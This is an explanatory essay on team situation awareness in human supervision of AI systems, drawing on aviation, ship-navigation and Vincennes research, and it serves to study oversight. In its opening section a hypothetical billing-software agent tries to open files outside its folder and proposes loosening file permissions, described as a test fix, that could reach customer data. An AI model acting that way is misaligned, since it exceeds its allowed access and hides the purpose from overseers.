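# Team Situation Awareness in the Joint Human Supervision of AI Systems

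## What it means for a team to be aware of what an AI system is doing

Team situation awareness is how well a group of people, taken together, knows what is going on in a situation it has to manage. The concept comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines and with one another. Researchers developed it in settings such as military aviation and command posts, where no one person can watch everything. The same difficulty arises in joint supervision, where two or more people are responsible for watching one or more AI systems and intervening when something goes wrong. Anyone who watches, interprets or decides as part of this arrangement is a supervisor. Researchers have run few experiments on human teams that supervise present-day AI. Most of the concepts and the evidence behind them come from ships, cockpits and control rooms, and it is uncertain how much of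 that evidence applies to supervising AI.

### Awareness in one person

In 1988, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situation awareness by three levels: perception, or noticing the relevant things in one's surroundings; comprehension, or understanding what they mean; and projection, or anticipating their state in the near future. An engineer perceives something when she reads in a log that an AI program has requested a password. She comprehends it if she realises that nothing in the program's task calls for a password. She reaches projection if she also works out that the program could be altering customer records within the hour. Accurate alerts can help a person perceive events without helping her understand them or anticipate what comes next.

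The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review written with military operations in mind, bases its case for the concept partly on a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This count shows that the link has been found many times, but it gives little indication of its strength. The review names military domains, not the supervision of today's AI.

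### Awareness in a team

A hypothetical company uses a dozen AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to maintain its billing software. Three people supervise them. Ruth watches the alerts that the agents' activity sets off, Imran reviews every code change the agents propose before it takes effect, and only Dana can stop the agents.

One afternoon Ruth gets a low-priority alert that an agent has tried several times to open files outside its own folder, and the system has blocked it. This happens most weeks, usually because of a mistyped file name. Imran is reading a proposed change that loosens some file permissions. The agent describes it as a fix for a failing test, and the test does fail without it. Dana knows that at four o'clock the company will connect the agents to live customer accounts. Each of them has an accurate view of their own part and little reason to worry.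 Together, the three facts suggest that an agent may be about to reach customer data that nobody meant it to have.

Between them, Ruth, Imran and Dana have perceived everything they needed to. Comprehension would require combining Ruth's fact with Imran's, and projection would require all three facts.

Team situation awareness is the degree to which a team has the awareness its task requires. Endsley's definition is stricter, requiring every member to have the awareness that his or her responsibilities require. The National Academies committee noted that it does not help for some members to have a piece of information if the member who needs it does not. If Ruth works out the whole danger at a quarter to four and writes it in a log that Dana never opens, the agents still go live, because Dana, who has the power to stop them, does not know about the danger. The same thing happens if Ruth assumes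 that Imran has already told Dana, or if she tells Dana only about "some permission errors", which gives Dana perception without comprehension.

Giving every supervisor all the information would not work, because a dozen agents produce more activity than one person can read. That is why the company has three supervisors. If Ruth also read every line of code, she would miss alerts. People in different roles also need different things from the same fact. The committee's example is the weather, which matters to an air operations planner because it affects flight patterns and to an army planner because it affects troops and supply vehicles. The committee therefore wanted displays that fit each role and let people see a colleague's view when the work calls for it.

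The members need to agree on a smaller set of facts. Shared situation awareness is the part of the team's awareness that two or more members both need and understand in the same way. For the invented team, it would include which agents are running, what they have permission to access, when the live connection starts and whether anyone has asked for a stop. It would not include Imran's opinion of the agents' programming style, because the others don't need it. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, though. If all three members think the connection starts tomorrow but it starts earlier, nobody will be watching when the agents go live.

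Team members have a shared mental model when they have similar knowledge of the system, the task and each other's roles. This knowledge changes slowly, while they must update their situation awareness as events happen. Because Ruth knows what Dana's job is, she can guess that Dana would want to hear about file permissions before four o'clock. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a review that applies Endsley's theory to teams with AI members, treats shared awareness as constituting a shared mental model. The National Academies committee instead lists shared mental models among the factors that help produce shared awareness. The distinction seems worth keeping, since colleagues who know each other's jobs perfectly can still miss what happened ten minutes ago.

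Some researchers start with the whole system of people and equipment instead of the individual mind. Distributed cognition is the study of thinking as work done by people, instruments and records together. A researcher taking this approach would treat the alert log, the agent's note on its change and the calendar entry for four o'clock as part of the thinking, and would trace how information moves among them. Distributed situation awareness is the related view that awareness belongs to the whole system, with each part holding a different but compatible piece of it. Researchers still dispute where a team's awareness lies and how to measure it.

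### Supervising work that a machine does

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits for an automated system, leaves the moment-to-moment work to it, monitors the results and steps in when necessary. This division of labour affects what awareness can achieve. The National Academies committee noted that when an AI system acts very fast or handles very large volumes of data, people can't be expected to catch an error before it occurs. They may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves afterwards. In such a case, Dana's projection concerns the system's next hundred actions.

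Supervisors also depend on automated aids to monitor the automation. Automation bias is relying on such an aid instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when Ruth overlooks a strange pattern in the raw log because her alert panel shows no alerts. A commission error is following an automated instruction that other available evidence contradicts, as when Imran approves a change on a code-checking program's instruction despite a failed test on his screen. A colleague might question Imran's approval, but Ruth's omission leaves no action to question, and Dana may well take her silence as a sign that all is well.

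*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings. It defines oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks" in the system's use for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that a risk calls for action. The risk may arise from the system's processes, its outputs or the context of use. Technology may support these people, who often work within distributed organisational structures that have to meet regulatory and economic requirements. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

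In this definition, "deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign and train overseers rather than count on someone happening to notice a problem. "Distributed" covers an operator who checks single outputs, a specialist who takes the borderline cases and developers who follow the system's behaviour over months. European law requires a second person for a few uses of AI. Under this definition, the measure of oversight is harm avoided rather than what the overseers know. Gaube and colleagues count situation awareness as one part of the capacity to intervene, along with authority, skill, willingness and coordination. A team could therefore understand a danger fully and still be ineffective because nobody had permission to act.

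There is a little direct evidence on how teams oversee current AI systems. Gaube and colleagues filled in a planning template for an AI hiring system and identified a risk that its two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They based this on the system's design, not on observing overseers at work. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they asked for a clear account of their role and for ways to exchange views with fellow overseers. These are preferences, and meeting them may or may not help overseers catch more errors.

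### Joint supervision in 2025 and 2026

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time in February 2026 for its fleet of 3,000 driverless cars. They do not follow particular cars. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) explains that a car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and the company's system assigns the request to a free assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant answers, usually within seconds, and returns to a "work assignment pool". The car can reject the advice. A separate team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Each assistant therefore sees only a brief part of a trip, and only after the software requests help. If the software misreads a street without registering any ambiguity, it sends no request.

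An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows how small a part of the situation a human supervisor may handle. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not determined the cause, so it is unclear whether the assistant missed the lights, misjudged them, or had a poor picture. The car had stopped correctly, and although it could reject advice, it drove on after the assistant's wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*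 (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the incident to challenge the industry's assurance that cars ignore dangerous advice. All seven companies that Markey questioned declined to say how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot compare the error with the number of interventions.

In Germany, two radiologists read each screening mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites where radiologists could use an AI system. The system tagged some images as normal and raised an alert when a radiologist cleared an image it had rated highly suspicious. Each radiologist chose whether to use the system for each image,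 and those who didn't use it did not see its results. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists saw the AI's results.

Such a pair lacks shared awareness of the AI's verdict, which may be an advantage, since a reader who never saw a "normal" tag cannot rely on it. Radiologists sent 8,032 images to conference despite that tag, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer, so the readers avoided 20 omission errors. In another 1,077 cases, radiologists first cleared the image and then accepted the AI's alert, and 204 of those cases were cancer. Overall, AI-supported pairs found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for pairs without AI. However, the radiologists decided when to use the system, so the groups were not random, and Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust for that. The comparison also does not show whether a pair does better when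 one reader sees the AI's opinion or when both do.

In a Swedish trial with 106,000 women, an AI system's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read an image, so the system's own output set how many people checked it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 44 percent less reading work, and 82 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds compared with 93 under standard reading. The difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, but the trial gives no sign that using fewer radiologists did harm.

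**AI software agents.** Imran's job already exists. A coding agent submits its work as a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that someone reviews before it joins the main code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that when a project requires approvals, the person who asked the company's Copilot agent for the work cannot count as an approver, so another reviewer has to approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this is to ensure an independent review. The other reviewer may not know what the request was for, as the person who wrote it does, and has to judge the change with less background and perhaps fewer assumptions.

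That other reviewer can be an AI system. Since September 2026, GitHub administrators have been able to count an approval from Copilot code review towards the required number, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), though the setting is off by default. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in July that an AI agent lands 65 percent of the product engineering changes for the Anthropic team behind Claude Code, the company's coding tool. People still review the critical changes, but the team relies increasingly on automated review for the product's outer layers. So the team has to know which changes a person has looked at, as well as what the changes do.

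Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* warns that without clear roles, people run private AI agents, duplicate work and lose their shared understanding of the work. It recommends keeping people and agents in the same message threads so that anyone can pick up where another left off. This advice comes from the company's own practice and is not supported by measurements. In the invented team, a shared thread would have shown Ruth's alert next to Imran's permission change before four o'clock, but one of the three would still have had to read both and see the connection.

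## How a ship's navigation team works out where it is

On a warship's bridge, one sailor, the plotter, combines several colleagues' observations into a single mark on a chart every few minutes. The best-known study of this work is by Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist who had navigated racing yachts. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) traces the study to November 1980, when he was aboard a US Navy ship to study its steam plant. After most of a week below the waterline, he spent his last hours on the navigation bridge, where the navigation team held his attention.

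By 1984 he was a civilian psychologist in a Navy laboratory that let him research whatever he liked, and he went back to sea to study how individuals think at work. He didn't realise until after his first period at sea how much it mattered that the team shared out the thinking. He made audio recordings of the teams and gave the people and the ship false names, calling the ship the Palau.

Far from land, one person navigates alone. Near a harbour, a team takes over because the ship's position has to be worked out more often than one person may be able to manage. Civilian ships have fewer people for this than Navy ships. According to *Piloting*, a chapter of the American navigation manual known as Bowditch, a civilian navigator must often take and plot the bearings himself, and has to leave out some of the steps that protect a Navy team from error.

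### One fix, step by step

Working out the ship's position is called taking a fix. Charles Bazerman's account in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996) describes a team of up to ten people taking a fix repeatedly, usually every three minutes. The information changes form several times on its way to the chart, and different people can see or hear it at each stage.

Suppose the ship is heading northeast at 10 knots. A lighthouse stands 2,000 yards due north of it and a water tower 2,000 yards due east. A radio mast stands northeast of the ship, 2,000 yards due east of the lighthouse. The plotter picks these three landmarks because their directions from the ship are well separated. At this point the landmarks are symbols printed on the chart, which anyone at the chart table can see but nobody outside can.

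The recorder, who stands beside the plotter, passes the names of the landmarks by telephone to two bearing takers, one on each side of the bridge. The bearing takers have no chart in front of them, so they have to find each landmark from its name.

Each bearing taker looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale. The scale is aligned by the gyrocompass, an electrically driven compass that points to true north. A bearing is the direction of an object in degrees clockwise from north. When the recorder gives the signal, the man on the port side lines up the lighthouse and reads 000. The tower bears 090 and the mast 045. With three landmarks and two bearing takers, one of the men has to take a second reading. Only the person at the sight sees both the landmark and its bearing.

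The bearing taker then reports the bearing in his sight by telephone, as three digits. Everyone on the circuit hears them, including the other bearing taker. The recorder writes them in the bearing log and repeats them aloud for the plotter. Anyone who missed the call can look them up in the log.

The plotter uses a protractor-like tool to draw each bearing as a line on the chart. If the lighthouse bears 000, the ship must lie on a line running due south from it. The three lines cross where the ship is. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the team can compare this with the depth printed on the chart.

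Finally, the plotter predicts where the ship will be at the next fix. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of Hutchins's 1990 chapter, explains that the three-minute interval makes this easy. In three minutes, a ship covers roughly 100 yards for each knot of speed. At 10 knots the ship will have moved about 1,000 yards, and the lighthouse should then bear about 331. If the bearing taker swaps two digits and reports 313, the plotter has reason to doubt the bearing before drawing anything.

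The navigator and an assistant supervise all this, and they too work mainly from the charts and logs. Bazerman points out that no one on the team is aware of everything going on at any moment.

### What the third line is for

Suppose the man on the port side misreads the scale and reports the lighthouse at 003 instead of 000. The plotter's line still passes through the lighthouse, but its angle is off by 3 degrees. At the ship, 2,000 yards away, the line is off by 2,000 × tan 3°, or about 105 yards.

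With bearings on only the lighthouse and the tower, nobody could tell from the chart that a bearing was wrong. Two lines that aren't parallel always cross somewhere, and these cross almost at a right angle, 105 yards west of the ship. In a narrow channel, a sandbank can lie within 105 yards of deep water.

The line from the mast passes through the ship's true position but misses that crossing, so the three lines form a triangle with sides of about 105, 111 and 156 yards. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that even good bearings leave a small triangle, and a bad one makes it bigger. The plotter therefore finds out that something is wrong just by doing his ordinary work. The ship is at the corner where the two good lines meet, but he can't tell which lines are good until somebody takes a bearing again.

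This check assumes that the errors in the bearings are independent. But all three bearings come from one gyrocompass, so if it is off by 3 degrees, all three lines are too. In this example, the lines would still meet at a single point, about 148 yards northwest of the ship. This is unlikely, because it only happens when the ship and the landmarks all lie on one circle, as the corners of a square do. With most layouts, a faulty gyrocompass would produce a triangle, but it could be small.

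A check that does not depend on the gyrocompass, such as the depth of the water, might still expose the fault. In a gCaptain forum discussion of *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner writes that Hutchins's description matches practice on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987, and that a second team plotted the position by radar at the same time. This team worked in the combat information center, the room where a warship's sensor data come together. The bridge could compare the two plots, and had a backup in case of fog.

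### How members catch one another's errors

The psychologist Colleen Seifert joined Hutchins in observing navigation teams on several ships during real operations. All the teams did their job satisfactorily, and their final output gave little sign of error. Seifert and Hutchins saw "surprisingly high rates of error", but the teams caught and corrected virtually all the errors. The paper does not give the number of errors. The observers could not count errors that both they and the team missed, so "virtually all" may overstate the share that was corrected.

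Seifert and Hutchins argue that to catch an error, a person must have access to it or to some sign of it, know enough to see that it is wrong, and be paying attention. Whether the person notices the error also depends on what they are using the information for. A bearing taker can treat 313 as three digits on a scale, but the plotter has to turn it into a direction, and notices that the direction is absurd. Seifert and Hutchins found that bearing takers often just read off the number and passed on errors they could have recognised if they had thought about where they were pointing.

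Access depends on what Hutchins calls a person's horizon of observation, the part of the others' work that the person can see or hear. The open telephone circuit widens this horizon. The starboard bearing taker doesn't need to know what his colleague has reported, but he hears it anyway and can object if it sounds wrong. A chart that several people can see has the same effect. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that many corrections came from people who were watching those around them. Private lines from each bearing taker to the recorder would be quieter, but only the recorder would hear an error.

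Knowledge overlaps because of how the Navy trains people. Novices start by gathering readings and later move on to recording and plotting, so their careers follow the same path as the information. The plotter has usually taken bearings himself, so when he receives an odd one he can guess how it went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned this. Trained navigators leave the ship and beginners replace them, so the team always has to train people while it fixes the ship's position.

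In one of their examples, a novice had to work out how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour at 1600. It was noon, and the ship was already some way west of the harbour entrance. The novice measured how far the ship travelled in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the entrance. If the ship was 20 miles out and making 10 knots, his mark would be 40 miles out, and the ship would reach it at 1400 and get home at 1800. It should instead have gone west for one more hour and then turned back. A more experienced man who was watching objected straight away, because he could see from the marks on the chart which problem the novice had mistakenly solved. Other novices within earshot could also learn from the correction.

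Corrections were not always so useful. Some were only complaints or orders to do better, because the person who had spotted the error was busy with his own part of the job. When the workload is heavy, people make more errors and have less attention left for catching other people's. Hearing everyone is also distracting, and training people in each other's jobs takes time. Hutchins later concluded from computer simulations of groups that more communication is not always better.

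Some ships had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who took no part in the calculations and only watched for errors. This guaranteed some attention to whether the plotted position made sense in the real world. But it left one fewer skilled person to do the work, and the evaluator often caught an error later than the people doing the work could have. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify these trade-offs. They observed teams without varying the arrangements, so their four conditions are a careful interpretation of what they saw and have not been tested experimentally.

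### Entering harbour without a gyrocompass

The Palau was entering San Diego harbour when an engineering breakdown cut its power and the gyrocompass failed. A large ship without power keeps moving for a long time, so the team still needed the ship's position every few minutes. In the book passages collected as *Social Structure and Goal Structure* (2020), Hutchins writes that the team "does not have the option of stopping work".

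When the gyrocompass fails, the magnetic compass immediately becomes the ship's main compass, according to *Compasses*, another chapter of Bowditch. Each bearing is then much harder to work out, because the sight on the bridge wing gives only the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow. To get a true bearing, someone has to add that angle to the magnetic compass heading and then correct for deviation, the error caused by the ship's own magnetism, and variation, the difference between magnetic and true north.

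In the lighthouse example, the compass might show a heading of 030, with a deviation of 2 degrees and a variation of 13. The lighthouse is 315 degrees clockwise from the bow. Since 30 + 2 + 13 + 315 = 360, the lighthouse is due north, or 000. Someone has to do this sum for each of three landmarks, every three minutes, while the ship drifts towards a harbour full of other vessels. Done separately, the three sums take nine additions. A designer with time to think would notice that the first three numbers are the same for every landmark. One person could add them once, to get 45, and another could add each landmark's angle as it came in, which would take only five additions.

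*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the team searched rather chaotically through different ways of calculating and sharing the work before settling into a stable arrangement. Hutchins judged it the sort of solution one would hope a designer could produce, though nobody had designed it. The members made some changes deliberately, but the division of mental work came mostly from each person adjusting to what was in front of him. For instance, a plotter who is falling behind may start asking for a half-finished sum, and the recorder may start offering it before he asks. Hutchins concluded that the organisation had found the solution before any of its members knew what it was.

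The open circuit and the overlapping knowledge probably made this possible, since people could hear who was overloaded and knew enough to take over some of the work. The sailors had always shared out small tasks this way without discussing it. But this was one incident, and a recording would contain little evidence of someone working out a better arrangement without saying so. The search for an arrangement also took time that the team might not have had if the ship had been closer to danger. A team under pressure might settle on the first arrangement that seems to work, even if it isn't a good one.

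### Does the team itself think?

Hutchins treated the team and its tools as a cognitive system that perceives, remembers and detects errors, which is a stronger claim than saying that the sailors depended on each other. On this view, fixing the ship's position is a computation that takes place mostly outside anyone's head.

The sociologist Graham Button admired the fieldwork but rejected the theory. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, argues that the description of the sailors' work would be just as good without any of the cognitive vocabulary. Sociologists had long studied how people coordinate a division of labour, and Button could not see what the language of computation added.

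Philosophers have objected on other grounds. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Blomberg separates several claims that readers of Hutchins tend to run together, including the claim that a team with its instruments computes something, which most critics can accept, and the claim that the team is an agent with its own memory and perceptions. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accept that the team and its instruments compute but deny that this is cognition, because they think cognitive processes all happen, as a matter of fact, in brains. Robert Rupert thinks calling such a system cognitive explains nothing more.

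Ludwig's *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* challenges the inference from what a group does to what a group is. If several people lift a piano that none of them could lift alone, each contributes to lifting it, but the group is not an additional lifter. Similarly, a group solves a problem when its members all intentionally contribute to solving it. Ludwig mainly criticizes a later paper by other authors, but the argument also applies to the Palau. Each sailor was trying to fix the ship's position, and their joint effort produced the fix.

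The new division of labour is a harder case because nobody intended it. Ludwig discusses a similar case, the network of footpaths that forms when people crossing a lawn tend to follow trails that others have worn. The paths may be efficient, but nobody set out to make them so, and Ludwig concludes that the walkers have not solved a problem. Hutchins would have to show why the sailors' unplanned arrangement is different.

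In a reply of sorts, *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013) describes distributed cognition as a way of looking at all thinking, including what goes on inside one brain, rather than a special kind of thinking that some groups do. This perspective is not an empirical claim, so no experiment could prove or disprove it. That answers the complaint that Hutchins misidentified where thinking happens, but it leaves Button's question open, because a perspective that can't be wrong is worth adopting only if it is useful. The reply also fits poorly with the 1995 book, where, on Blomberg's reading, Hutchins held that words such as "remembering" are more than metaphors when applied to the team.

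The findings about errors don't depend on this dispute. A critic who thinks only people have minds can still accept that the team produced good positions despite many individual errors, and that this depended on who could hear what. The dispute matters more when someone has to act. Knowledge attributed to "the system" is no help if the officer giving the helm orders doesn't have it, just as a log entry is no help to Dana if she never opens it.

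### How AI supervision differs from the bridge

Work on a ship's bridge has become more like supervising AI since Hutchins's fieldwork. *Navigation Processes*, also from Bowditch, describes crews shrinking as ships adopt satellite positioning and automated systems, and the navigator becoming a manager of equipment and people. This change brings problems that paper charts did not have. In 2017, for example, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker after its crew lost track of which console controlled the steering.

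The older bridge is in some ways too favourable a model for supervising AI, because its team had a known procedure, a slow cycle and independent landmarks. People who supervise AI systems often have none of these.

A position fix follows the same steps every time, and everyone knows roughly what the result should look like, so a wrong bearing stands out. Blomberg cites the human-computer interaction researchers Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who think Hutchins's approach suits highly structured systems with an overall goal. An AI agent can fix a failing test in a dozen acceptable ways, so Imran, who reviews code changes in the invented billing team, has no predicted result to compare with the agent's change. He could work out which files the job should need and check whether the agent changed any others. That expectation is useful, but much less precise than a bearing of 331.

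The ship's three-minute cycle gives someone time to say that a number sounds wrong. A software agent can take hundreds of actions in three minutes, and a remote assistant who answers a driverless car within seconds leaves a colleague little chance to object. An organisation can add pauses at chosen points, for example by having GitHub hold a change until a second person approves it. Supervisors of software may be better off than sailors in this respect, since Dana can stop the billing agents and think, whereas the crew of the Palau could not stop the ship.

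The training is different too. The plotter could guess how a bearing had gone wrong because he used to take bearings. Imran has presumably written code, which helps him when an agent makes a mistake a programmer would make, but may help less when it fails in a way no programmer would. If agents take over the simple jobs that beginners used to learn on, later reviewers may lack that experience.

Independence is the hardest of the three to reproduce. Misreading the bearing of a lighthouse doesn't affect the bearing of the water tower. But when an agent writes a code change, its explanation and its test, the same misunderstanding can affect all of them. They will then agree with each other, just as three bearings from a faulty gyrocompass can meet at one wrong point. A second AI system reviewing the change may share the misunderstanding if it uses the same underlying model.

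The sociologist Bruno Latour, reviewing the book, objected that Hutchins wrote as if the world were simply there to be compared with the chart. The same body of engineers and mapmakers that drew the chart also put the landmarks on Point Loma, at the mouth of San Diego harbour, for navigators to use. Supervisors of AI would likewise need someone to build them sources of evidence that the agent does not write. The billing team already has one in Ruth's alert, which came from the system that blocked the agent, but it has no one in the plotter's role to compare the alert with the agent's own explanation.

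## How the combat information center of USS Vincennes misread an airliner

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing on its normal route to Dubai, and the ship's radar recorded the climb correctly, but several people in the ship's combat information center believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

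The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded radar data and the buttons that many of the operators pressed. But Dotterway (1992) points out in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, that nobody had recorded the voice circuits inside the ship. Any account of what the crew told each other therefore relies on their memories, although the tapes show what they could have seen.

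### Seven minutes

The captain, Will Rogers, sat in front of large screens. An officer with the call sign "Golf Whiskey" sat on his left and advised him on air threats. Elsewhere in the room, an air-warfare coordinator, an information coordinator and an identification operator tracked individual aircraft and reported by voice circuit.

At 06:43 Greenwich time, mid-morning in the Gulf, the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats. At 06:47 the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the Iranian military. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, heading almost straight for the ship. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification operator checked the airline schedule and, because the flight was late, decided that the aircraft was not that flight.

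The ship began sending radio warnings at 06:49. The pilot, who was probably listening to air traffic control instead, never answered. At 06:50 the identification operator announced a possible F-14. One of the ship's two guns jammed at about the same time, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

At 06:51 the air adviser told the task force commander in Bahrain that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned it first. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signals that a fighter might send out. He heard reports of falling altitude at about 06:53:45 and gave the order to fire at 06:54:05. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet.

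Fogarty estimated that about 3 minutes 40 seconds passed between Rogers first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Rogers spent much of that time directing the fight with the gunboats.

### Where the F-14 came from

Navy ships identify aircraft partly by sending a coded radio query, which a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. Military aircraft can answer in Mode II. Airliners answer in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. The ship's main computer system received only a Mode III reply from Flight 655, with the code 6760.

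The identification operator also had a separate display for making his own queries. It showed replies from an area he had selected, called the gate, which did not move with the aircraft. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. In that time the airliner flew several miles towards the ship, while the gate stayed near the airport. His display then showed a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

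Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent this reply, because layers of air near the sea were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. Nobody identified the aircraft. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigators suspected a C-130 transport, but that a C-130's signal differs from an F-14's. The position of the gate makes Fogarty's explanation plausible but does not prove it.

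The operator had said "possible F-14", but within about a minute an assistant had typed just "F-14" next to the aircraft's symbol on a large screen, and the air adviser had reported an F-14 to Bahrain, also without the word "possible". The information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III response, which a fighter could also have sent. The commander in Bahrain had no live data from the ship, so his agreement to fire gave the identification more authority but provided no new evidence for it.

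Recent experience also made a fighter seem more likely. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But these figures cover only the aircraft the ships chose to challenge, and more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region every week.

General George Crist, who reviewed the report, thought the air-defence team was convinced the aircraft was an F-14 once it had been labelled as one. A team that still considered it unknown would have had a reason to find out what it was. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also reviewed the report and argued that the label made little difference, because without it the aircraft would still have been "unknown, assumed enemy" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. That may be right about the rules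 for opening fire, but it overlooks the label's effect on the search for evidence.

### "Possible COMAIR"

At about 06:51 an officer jumped up and told Rogers and the air adviser "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it.

A 1993 U.S. Naval Institute article identifies the officer as Lieutenant William Montford and places him right behind Rogers. His job was to record events. According to a fuller release of the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, the officer with this job had a worktable but no console, though he could see the large screens and the air adviser's readout. Montford had noticed the aircraft rising slowly at 8,000 to 9,000 feet.

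Montford met Seifert and Hutchins's conditions for catching an error because he could see the evidence, understood it and was paying attention. He also spoke up, but Rogers only raised a hand to show he had heard, which didn't direct anyone to check whether Montford was right. Somebody could have compared two altitude readings or looked at the airline schedule again, allowing for a delay. The investigators' timeline shows no sign that anyone did, and Crowe noted that nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 identification.

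The screens also made the airliner look out of place. It was between 3 and 4 miles from the center of a 20-mile-wide air corridor, well inside it. But the screens showed the corridor as a single line, and Rogers had noticed that airliners usually kept to the middle. He counted the aircraft's position as a reason for suspicion.

### The descent that never happened

The following figures from Fogarty's timeline compare the altitudes in the ship's system with those that crew members later remembered.

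| Greenwich time | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitudes recalled (feet) |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 06:52 | 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 06:52 | 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 06:53 | 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 and 7,700 |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and 7,800 |

The altitudes the crew remembered are too high for the early moments and mostly too low for the later ones, so together they describe a climbing aircraft as descending. Some of these memories may come from after the missiles hit. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after impact, when it was falling into the sea. Without a voice recording, it is hard to know how many people believed the aircraft was descending before Rogers fired.

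Most of the descent reports came from the information coordinator. Crist wrote that they could not have come from his display, which would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or that he called out only ranges and others took them for altitudes. Anyone who took ranges of "eleven, ten, nine" miles for thousands of feet would have heard an aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate of descent Crist gives. But the coordinator testified that he had reported a falling altitude, so mishearing cannot be the whole explanation.

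A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking, so he may have perceived the dive he expected. This explanation is reasonable but remains a guess, because the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and the tapes don't show whether he distorted the information in this way or just misread it.

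Three other members of the watch supported the report of a descent. Crowe said it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had heard the coordinator and then agreed with him, four people were repeating one observation. The air adviser passed the descent on to Rogers without looking at the readout in front of him, which would have shown a climb. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt them". According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the psychologist Richard Nisbett later told a congressional committee that people under stress may treat other people's judgments as fact.

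The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably didn't determine the decision to fire, since the aircraft was still approaching and had ignored every warning. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system.

### Changed jobs and a crowded circuit

Rogers had reorganised the room for duty in the Gulf, moving his best air-defence officer into the air adviser's seat beside him. This officer now followed the air picture for the Vincennes and the other ships in the force, and handled radio communication with Bahrain about both the aircraft and the gunboats. According to the fuller release, the position also included recommending the ship's course and speed. Fogarty concluded that this workload made it harder for the officer to assess the aircraft independently.

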